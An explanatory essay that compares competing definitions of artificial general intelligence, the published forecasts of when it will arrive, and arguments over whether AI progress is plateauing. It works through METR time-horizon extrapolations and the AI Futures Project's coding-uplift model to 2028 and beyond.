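# Will Artificial General Intelligence Arrive by Around 2028? The Forecasts and the Case That AI Progress Is Plateauing

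## What AGI, a timeline and a plateau mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that matches people across most or all cognitive work, unlike a program that only plays Go or only predicts the shapes of proteins. Some heads of AI laboratories expect it by about 2028. Of those who disagree, some think AI progress is already levelling off, while others expect progress to continue but think AGI is a decade or more away. Much of the disagreement comes from how people define the terms. People who give different dates often mean different things by AGI, and "plateau" covers at least four claims, some of which are compatible with AGI arriving soon.

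Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper for a conference on nanotechnology and security. His definition covered systems that rival the human brain in complexity and could do the work of a human intelligence in industry or war. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) compares it with later definitions. A few years after Gubrud's paper, Shane Legg, who went on to co-found DeepMind, suggested the same term to Ben Goertzel, a colleague who was planning a book on thinking machines. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), Legg recalled that he meant a field of study. People online then began to ask when "AGI" would arrive, using the field's name for a thing that had no agreed definition.

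### Four definitions of AGI

Legg's standard for AGI is the lowest of the four that matter here. In the Google DeepMind interview, he described "minimal AGI" as a machine that can do at least any mental task that an ordinary person can. He proposes a two-stage test. First, the system attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which the testers already know how ordinary people perform, and it fails if it falls short on any of them. If it passes, a team gets a month or two to look for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system cannot. They may inspect its internals and try whatever they like. If they find none, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes.

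This standard is low in that it requires no brilliance, but a system that meets it must have no gaps, and AI systems have them. The gaps Legg cited in December 2025 were in learning a new job over weeks and judging which of two cars in a picture is really the bigger one. Because he insists on generality, he also dislikes the proposal to call a system AGI once it can turn $100,000 into $1 million, since a trading algorithm might manage that and be able to do nothing else.

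Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the laboratories' forecasts, thinks Legg's standard for AGI is too low. Legg had defined it as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks people can typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus objected that the two of them had discussed the term differently in public a year earlier, and that the new wording changed the standard. Legg defends using an ordinary human standard because a higher one would exclude many people, whom everybody considers generally intelligent. That seems a fair reason, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the standard changed.

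Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder, has a stricter definition of AGI, which requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. According to the Free Press Journal (2026), he has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which a system trained only on what people knew up to 1911 would have to work out general relativity by itself, as Einstein did in 1915. Nearly every human would fail this test, which implies that Hassabis wants AGI to match the best minds as well as cover every kind of ability. Legg calls that level "full AGI", and The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI. The two founders could therefore agree entirely about the future and still give dates for "AGI" several years apart, because they define it differently.

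Even the same person doesn't always use the term AGI in the same way. In September 2026 Legg, Hassabis and their Google colleague James Manyika launched a forum for essays on AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, which is closer to Hassabis's definition than to Legg's minimal one.

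The third definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. If an hour of a lawyer's work costs $100, the system must do the same work for $500 or less. Summaries of FRI's AGI question often omit half of these conditions.

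A footnote on the same page gives a different version, in which a commercial system beats the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, with no limit on cost. The top is a considerably higher standard than the 90th percentile, which a hundred of every thousand accountants exceed. The longer wording is the one to use, since the institute gives it as the definition it put to the panel. The panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will *agree* that such a system exists, so their dates include the time it takes to reach that agreement.

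AI Impacts, a research project that surveys machine-learning researchers, uses the most demanding of these definitions. Its surveys ask when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This wording appears in the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and again in the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022). Respondents were to ignore any aspect of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself. "Every task" includes physical work such as plumbing and surgery, and because machines must also be cheaper than workers, the lawyer's machine now has to cost less than $100. The definition is looser than Legg's in one respect, because it refers to machines in the plural, so many specialised machines might satisfy it without any single general system among them.

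The middle two definitions, FRI's and Hassabis's, have no clear order. A system could outwork nine professionals in ten across the whole economy and never produce a new theory of gravity, which would satisfy FRI's question but not Hassabis's definition. Another might pass the Einstein Test at a hundred times the price of a physicist. Legg's minimal AGI requires less skill than either, while high-level machine intelligence sets a stricter standard than both for breadth and cost. Legg says that people whose dates are far from his own often turn out to be using another definition, and that in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen.

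Some forecasts are about milestones that would come before AGI. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, forecasts when one such milestone, which it calls the automated coder, will arrive. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which the leading AI company, if it had to give up either its human programmers or its use of AI for coding, would give up the programmers. A system could reach that point and still be unable to do other kinds of work, such as running a shop.

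### What a date in a forecast means

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some named milestone, will arrive. It should spread probability over a range of years. For example, a forecaster might give AGI an 18% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030. The remaining 50% would cover all later years, none of them above 18%, and the possibility that AGI never arrives.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
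|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 18% | 18% |
| 2028 | 14% | 32% |
| 2029 | 10% | 42% |
| 2030 | 8% | 50% |
| Later or never | 50% | |

The mode, the single most likely year, is 2027. The median, the year by which the running total reaches 50%, is 2030. The median is later because the forecast is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive very late, and the probability assigned to those late years moves the median later without changing the mode. A journalist could correctly write that this forecaster's most likely year for AGI is 2027, or that the forecaster thinks AGI probably won't arrive before 2030 (a 58% chance). Writing that the forecaster "expects AGI in 2027" would be misleading, since the forecaster gives an 82% chance that it won't arrive that year.

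The mode is also more sensitive than the median to small changes in a forecast. If the forecaster moves three percentage points of probability from 2027 to 2028, the mode shifts by a year, but the median doesn't change.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a famous case of this confusion. It tells the story of the arrival of superhuman AI period by period, so it had to set that arrival in a particular year, and many readers took the title for a prediction. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and his colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. Headlines also tend to give only the nearest date. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports a remark by Hassabis that AGI was two to three years off, which from October 2026 means 2028 or 2029. The article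 gives both years, but its title gives only 2028. Neither year is a median or a mode, because the reported range comes with no probability.

A conditional forecast is one that holds only if something else happens, and it is easy to quote without its condition. The FRI panel gives a good example. Its median expert put an 80% chance on the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists. *If* that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. News summaries shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", but half of 80% is 40%, so on these figures the experts think it somewhat more likely than not that 2050 will pass without it. To find the date with even odds overall, one needs the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That falls about halfway between 2050 and 2065, in the late 2050s. (The sum is rough, because each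 published figure is a median across the panel, and medians taken separately don't multiply exactly.)

Some forecasts also have unstated conditions. A forecast that extends a trend line assumes that whatever has driven the trend, such as yearly growth in spending on chips, will continue.

### How developers make and measure a language model

The systems in dispute are mostly large language models, which are networks of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the developer adjusts the parameters to reduce the errors a little. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't make it a good assistant, so developers train it further. Much of this further training is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts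 a problem many times and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed, for example by reaching a correct answer or producing a program that passes its tests. RL is easiest to apply to verifiable tasks, meaning those where someone can check success quickly and clearly. After training, users can still get better answers by increasing test-time compute, the computation a model uses on a problem when it is in use. For instance, they can let it write out a long chain of reasoning or try several solutions and pick one. Developers also build agents, which run a model in a loop with tools. The model runs a search or executes some code, reads the results and chooses its next step.

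Each of these can improve while another stalls, so "scaling has stopped working" is unclear unless the speaker says which stage has stalled. Only training changes the parameters, so a deployed model does not ordinarily get better at a job by doing it. Legg had this weakness in mind when he spoke of learning a job over weeks.

One common measure of progress is the time horizon, from the evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026, so it should succeed about four times in five on software tasks that take a skilled person about that long.

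The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Readers can use it to compare models that were never given the same tests, but a point on the scale has no meaning outside the index.

### Four things "plateau" can mean

The narrowest claim is that each extra unit of computing power now buys a smaller gain. This is true, and it has been true all along. Researchers describe pretraining with scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data and computing power. In a simple version the part of the error that training can remove, *E*, depends on computing power *C* as

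*E* = *A* × *C*^(−*b*)

where *A* and *b* are constants. Take *b* = 0.05 for illustration. Ten times the computing power multiplies *E* by about 0.89, a cut of 11%, and the next 11% cut takes ten times as much again. Somebody who complains of diminishing returns per chip has found what the formula predicts. It would be bigger news if the tenfold step itself began to buy less than the formula implies.

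A second claim is that measured ability is growing more slowly each year, judged by ECI points or by how fast time horizons double. The yearly rate depends on the returns to computing power, how quickly the supply of computing power grows, and how much training methods improve. A laboratory that multiplies its computing power by ten every two years will see *E* fall at a steady percentage rate despite diminishing returns. If money or electricity runs short, progress slows even though every scaling law still holds. Benchmark scores can also level off because models already answer nearly every question correctly, which leaves the test unable to measure further improvement.

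A plateau can also mean a ceiling, where present methods will never do certain things, however much computing power they get. Yearly trends in test scores are poor evidence for or against a ceiling, because scores can rise quickly until they reach it, or rise on tests that don't measure the missing ability. In an April 2026 interview that Tom's Guide describes, Hassabis named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as problems still to solve. Legg told Google DeepMind's interviewer that he saw no fundamental blockers, but that continual learning would probably need changes to the algorithms and the architecture, such as a store of recent experience that the developer later trains back into the model. A person can therefore believe that present methods have a ceiling and still expect AGI in a few years, provided they also expect the methods to change in time.

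The last claim is about the economy. Firms adopt new tools slowly, so AI's effects on output and employment may be small and delayed even as the systems improve quickly. Systems well short of AGI can also have large effects. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel to place AI in 2040 on a scale of social impact, where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. On average, experts gave a 70% chance that AI would reach level 8 or above. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance that it will exist by 2039, so most of the impact they foresee must come without it. Minimal AGI could also arrive and change little for a while, because a system could pass Legg's test while costing fifty times as much as the person it matches.

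## The dates forecasters give, and how they have moved

Published dates for AGI, or for milestones close to it, range from 2027 to about 2050. Some come from a single sentence in a magazine interview and others from thousands of survey responses, so it helps to know the method behind each date before comparing them.

### Remarks, models, crowds and surveys

Laboratory heads mostly give their dates to journalists. Demis Hassabis, for instance, said AGI was two to three years away in an October 2026 profile in the Wall Street Journal's magazine, down from the three to five years he gave earlier in the year. Mint carries the profile as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. Hassabis, now Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chair, gave up the daily running of the laboratory in August, according to Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas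 em dois a três anos* (2026).

Between December 2025 and October 2026, the near end of Hassabis's forecast range for AGI moved about two years earlier and the far end about six. In December he told Axios that AGI could still be five to ten years away, which meant 2030 to 2035, according to Tom's Guide. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news site The Paper, reports that in April he thought AGI very likely within five years, and that in June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take one.

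Hassabis's reasons for changing his mind are unclear because the profile gives no calculation. Tom's Guide credits the progress of AI agents, while 澎湃新闻 points partly to Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs. According to Tom's Guide, he has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take the technology more seriously. He may well believe the date, but it is weaker evidence of when AGI will arrive if he gave it partly for that purpose.

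Shane Legg's forecast is better specified because it includes a probability, a year and a definition. The Decoder reported that, in a December 2025 interview, he gave minimal AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have been vaguer. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in April 2025 that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all predicted AGI within five years, which for Altman means by spring 2030. For Amodei, they cite a January 2025 Wall Street Journal report in which he said AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI", roughly a system that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make that prediction precise enough to be proved wrong, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true.

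Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, wrote a 167-page letter to his investors dated 28 November 2026. Mint, drawing on the broadcaster NDTV, reports that he expects AGI around 2027–2028. He has a financial stake in being right, which should make him careful, but he also has investors to persuade.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a sceptical view in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, titled "AGI is still a decade away". When Patel asked about the bottlenecks, Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work," according to an essay by the forecasting company FutureSearch, hosted on Longterm Wiki. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, disputes the route to AGI more than the date. He has long argued that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence at all, which doesn't imply a particular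 year.

The AI Futures Project builds a quantitative model instead. Each forecaster chooses settings for the unknown quantities, runs the model many times to get a spread of dates, and then adjusts the result for whatever the model may have left out. Readers can see which assumption produced which date, but the assumptions are still personal judgements, and two colleagues using the same model often differ by a couple of years. The latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), puts the expected arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027.

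Metaculus is a website where anyone can register, enter a range of dates for a question and revise it at any time. The site combines the entries into a running median that gives more weight to recent ones. The harder of its two main AGI questions requires a single system that can, among other things, withstand two hours of adversarial questioning by human judges and assemble a model car from its parts. The easier question, on "weakly general AI", has no such physical task. In July 2026 Metaculus's own list of questions showed August 2028 for the easier question, from about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the harder one, from about 1,900. A reader commenting on a post by the AI Futures Project (2026) gave Metaculus's AGI median as February 2033 on 4 September. The forecasters are self-selected, and many of the entries may be old.

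The Forecasting Research Institute chooses its panel and surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes changes over time easier to interpret. In April and May 2026, the median date for AGI was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters, assuming it arrives before 2100. The superforecasters' earlier date is a little surprising, since Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress more than AI experts had (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

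AI Impacts surveys far more people, but less often. In autumn 2023 it wrote to researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied. It asked some respondents by what year high-level machine intelligence would have a given chance of arriving, and others how likely it was to arrive by a given year, because the two wordings produce different dates. It then fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

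The same survey also asked when machines could fully automate every *occupation*, and the 50% date was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. The 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that many respondents had no settled date in mind and worked one out from the wording. The survey is therefore poor evidence for any particular year, though it does show well that researchers had become less sceptical.

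The table lists these forecasts with the newest first.

| Forecaster | Date of statement | Milestone | Forecast | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 28 Nov 2026 | AGI: human level or beyond on a wide range of intellectual tasks | Around 2027–2028 | Investor letter, reported by Mint |
| AI Futures Project | 10 Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would sooner keep it than the world's best human researchers working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | Models and judgement, Lifland and colleagues |
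| AI Futures Project | 10 Nov 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |
| Demis Hassabis | Oct 2026 | AGI: the full cognitive range of the human brain | Two to three years | Interview, in Mint |
| Metaculus, harder question | 4 Sept 2026 | A general system that passes several set tests, including a physical one | Median Feb 2033 | Open crowd, about 1,900 people in July |
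| Metaculus, easier question | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | Median Aug 2028 | Open crowd, about 1,800 people |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | AGI: beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at up to five times the cost | Median 2050, if before 2100 | Repeated panel |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | As above | Median 2047, if before 2100 | Repeated panel |
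| Shane Legg | Dec 2025 | Minimal AGI: the mental tasks an ordinary person can do | 50% by 2028 | Interview, in The Decoder |
| Andrej Karpathy | Oct 2025 | AGI | About a decade | Interview |
| Sam Altman | By Apr 2025 | AGI, not defined | Within five years | Public remarks, cited by Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Dario Amodei | Jan 2025 | AI that surpasses human intelligence | Possible by 2027 | Public remark, cited by Kokotajlo and colleagues |
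| AI Impacts | Autumn 2023 | High-level machine intelligence: every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 50% by 2047 | Survey of 2,778 researchers |

### From *AI 2027* to November 2026

*AI 2027* did not predict AGI in 2027, and its authors did not withdraw such a prediction as the year came closer, though a common account says they did both.

When the AI 2027 team began work in the summer of 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, a burst of progress in which AI systems build better AI systems, was 2027. By publication in April 2025, it had moved to 2028. *Introducing AI 2027*, which his co-author Scott Alexander published on Astral Codex Ten that day, explains that the team left the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode, the year he thought most likely, "and because it would be annoying to change". Alexander and others on the team had medians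 in the later 2020s or early 2030s, and he suggested reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast one, with only about a one-in-five chance of faster progress. Eli Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. FutureSearch, which helped write the forecast behind the scenario, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, according to its essay on Longterm Wiki.

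The team's dates then moved later, but from these medians rather than from 2027. Lifland moved his to 2033 in July 2025, citing corrections to errors in the team's model and new evidence which suggested that AI tools were slowing experienced programmers down. In November he moved it to 2035, after seeing early results from a replacement model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presented that replacement at the end of December. It put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, in significant part because the project now expected AI to speed up AI research less in the years before that point.

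Those three to five years are the difference between two models, but news articles reported them as a delay in the forecasters' own dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead published a correction on 27 January 2026, which Longterm Wiki preserves. The correction shows that each man's median shifted gradually. To reduce the confusion, they also changed the default settings on the model's public website from Lifland's to Kokotajlo's. Lifland's settings gave later dates, so comparing the website with what Kokotajlo had said in 2025 suggested a bigger delay than either man had made to his own forecast.

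By spring 2026, the dates were moving earlier instead. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, as AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports. The update estimated that METR's time horizons were doubling every four to four and a half months. The model used at the time predicted when the automated coder would arrive by extending the trend in time horizons, so faster doubling meant an earlier date.

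In August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* listed two serious weaknesses in forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows how long a horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite length would be enough. People also disagree about whether the trend should steepen as computing power grows, and the answer can change the date enormously. The group therefore added two other ways to estimate when the milestone will be reached, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and the other on those companies' revenue. Its dates became slightly earlier, and its forecasters became a little more confident in them. Kokotajlo's settings at that point gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

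The largest move came on 10 November. All the forecasters in the group now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development down. Lifland's previous median was about 2030, according to a comment of his reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Lifland and colleagues say the biggest single reason for the change was a report from METR. It estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months before, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group. The 1.7-fold speed-up also put the real world five months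 ahead of the *AI 2027* story.

Forecasters should change their dates after such a surprise, but how far depends on how good the report is, which outsiders can't fully judge. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but added it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research.

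The group tried several methods, which put the superhuman AI researcher anywhere from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from the group's full model, after the group discarded every simulated future that didn't match the 1.7-fold speed-up. When it also required a smaller speed-up of 1.2-fold in May 2026, the dates moved later. The latest date comes from extending the trend in Anthropic staff's estimates of how much AI speeds them up. Most of the methods draw on METR's report or on Anthropic's figures about itself, so an error in either would shift several of the dates together, which makes their agreement less reassuring. The forecasters published quickly and asked readers to point out mistakes, although they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusion.

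Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI closely, takes the report seriously but has changed his forecast less than some others have. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks many people are responding to evidence they should have accepted months ago, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their internal pace, and that some are now overcorrecting.

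### What remains once the definitions match

A stricter definition of AGI seems to add roughly five years to forecasts that put it in the near future. The forecast dates for Metaculus's easier and harder questions are about four and a half years apart, and Legg expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

When a forecast was made matters about as much. At the end of 2025, people usually placed in opposing camps gave similar dates. Journalists could present Karpathy as a sceptic and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, as an alarmist, but Karpathy's decade pointed to about 2035 and so did Lifland's median for AGI. Hassabis was saying 2030 to 2035, and Legg's date for full AGI, the level nearest to Hassabis's definition, worked out at roughly 2031 to 2034. Hassabis and Lifland have since given dates several years earlier, so part of the gap between their newest statements and Karpathy's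 from October 2025 reflects what happened in 2026.

Some forecasters disagree even when they consider the same milestone and deadline. Anthropic said it expected its milestone to be reached by its deadline, but Redwood Research's author put the probability at about 6%.

Matching forecasts by the level of skill they require can also widen the gap between them. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts used a lower standard, the 90th-percentile professional, yet their answers imply about a 20% chance that AI will meet it by 2039.

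Other differences between those two forecasts explain part of the gap. The institute's cost limit and its wait for the panel's agreement both make its date later. Its experts had to allow for wars, regulation and pauses, whereas the AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. The experts also answered in spring, half a year before METR's report. Allowing five years for cost and agreement, which is generous, would move the AI Futures Project's even odds to around 2033. If the experts have since moved their date three years closer, as Lifland did with his for the superhuman AI researcher, their median would be 2047. The gap would still be about fourteen years, or more if the experts' figure included the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century.

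## The case for AGI by around 2028

People who expect AGI by about 2028 measure progress in different ways, but most of them rely on the same argument:

1. Pretraining, RL, test-time compute and agents have driven recent progress, and all four will keep working through 2028.
2. Measured ability will therefore keep growing at about its recent rate.
3. At that rate, AI will go from tasks that take a skilled person a week to tasks that take a year within about two years.
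4. Before then, AI will do much of the work of AI research, which will shorten whatever distance remains.
5. So AGI will probably arrive by about 2028.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made the first premise the core of an article he published in March 2025. He argued only for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, a weaker conclusion than the one above. When he reviewed the article in October 2026, he judged that all four drivers had kept working so far.

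The second premise doesn't follow from the first, because each driver could keep working and still add less every year. A forecaster also has to decide which trend will continue. Todd says that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one, and several of his numbers for 2026 turned out too low.

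Leopold Aschenbrenner made an earlier version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024. He measured progress in tenfold increases. Computing power for training was growing about tenfold every two years, and better algorithms contributed roughly as much again. "Unhobbling", his word for changes such as giving a chatbot tools and time to think, added more. He wrote that such increases had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler to that of a good high-school student between 2019 and 2023, and that a second jump of the same size by 2027 could plausibly produce a system able to do an AI researcher's job. The comparison with schoolchildren is the weak part of the argument because it has no unit, so nobody can check whether two jumps are equal. Most later versions use time horizons, which do have a unit.

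The fourth premise is a feedback loop in AI development. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez explains that if a company hands much of its coding and experiments to its AI, the next model arrives sooner and takes over more of the work, so the one after that arrives sooner still. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic might be only a year or two from a model that builds its successor by itself. Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, has moved his estimate of when full recursive self-improvement will become possible from 2028 to 2027, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026).

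### Working the extrapolation

METR measures a model's time horizon by first having skilled contractors attempt each task and recording how long successful attempts take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. METR reads the horizon from this curve.

If horizons double every *d* months, the time *T* that they take to grow from *H*₀ to *H*₁ is

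*T* = *d* × log₂(*H*₁ / *H*₀)

In spring 2026 the longest 50% horizon was about 16 hours, from an early version of Claude Mythos. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings. The 16-hour figure is a lower bound. When METR added the model to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer.

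In November, METR published results from a larger set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The longer-term trend is much slower. When METR (2026) revised its method in January, the average doubling time since 2019 was 196 days, or about six and a half months, even with the recent speed-up included.

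The table applies both rates to the two starting points for the 50% horizon, and to the 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes that METR reported for the early Claude Mythos. It assumes a 40-hour working week and projects forward from GPT-6 Astra's release in September.

| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon of 16 hours, spring 2026 | 7.0 | 25 months (spring 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |
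| 50% horizon of 40 hours, September 2026 | 5.6 | 20 months (May 2028) | 40 months (end of 2029) |
| 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, spring 2026 | 9.3 | 34 months (early 2029) | 65 months (autumn 2031) |

An error in the starting point would change the forecast date little. If GPT-6 Astra's true horizon were 20 hours, AI would reach the year-long task one doubling later, a delay of less than four months at the fast rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far uncertainty about the human times affects the results. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger contractors on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling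 time.

Whether the doubling time is 3.6 or seven months makes a much bigger difference, and so does the required success rate. An employer would probably want better than even odds that a year of work will succeed, and at 80% even the faster trend reaches year-long tasks only after 2028. The 80% horizon may not be growing that fast, either. Todd forecast that it would reach about six hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought this was on track. If he is right, it will have doubled only about once in eight months.

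Measurements on real work also point to a later date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's own research tasks of two to four hours. Repeating the same calculation from a 50% horizon of three hours puts year-long tasks in summer 2029 at the fast rate and spring 2032 at the slow one. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons on such work are also growing more slowly than METR's trend implies, which would make both dates later.

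All these calculations treat every doubling as an equal step. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that the steps are unequal. Extending the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases, because two-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Leading models had passed that easy stretch by 2025, so it inflates the early part of the trend more than the recent part. The third premise depends on how difficulty grows between week-long and year-long tasks, which is a separate question.

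### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's model tracks effective compute instead of simply extending a trend over time. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better methods, so it doubles if a new training method gets the same result from half the computing power.

A forecaster first sets how fast chips and human research are adding to effective compute. The forecaster then sets how much effective compute is needed for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In the original version, the forecaster instead chose the time horizon an automated coder would need, and the model calculated the effective compute required to reach it. The model then steps forward in time, with AI writing more of the research code and choosing better experiments as it improves. This makes effective compute grow faster, which speeds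 up AI progress further. Since August, the model has also accounted for the training needed before a better method can improve an AI, which makes very sudden progress less likely.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simpler calculation that gives similar dates and is easier to follow. It uses coding uplift, the number of times faster that AI makes a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the quantity that doubles is the uplift minus 1. If the uplift is *u* now and an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, the wait is

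*T* = *d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1))

In August, Daniel Kokotajlo's middle estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. At that rate, reaching the required uplift takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028. The next table changes one setting at a time.

| Setting changed | Arrival of the automated coder |
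|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months, from Anthropic's surveys after a correction | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32, the full model's middle value | September 2028 |

None of these changes moves the date by much more than a year, which is why the group prefers this method to time horizons. The method's main weakness is its inputs. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, as the forecasters acknowledge, while METR thinks its study underestimated how much AI helps because people who expected it to be useful were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's figure of 2 is a judgement that falls between these estimates.

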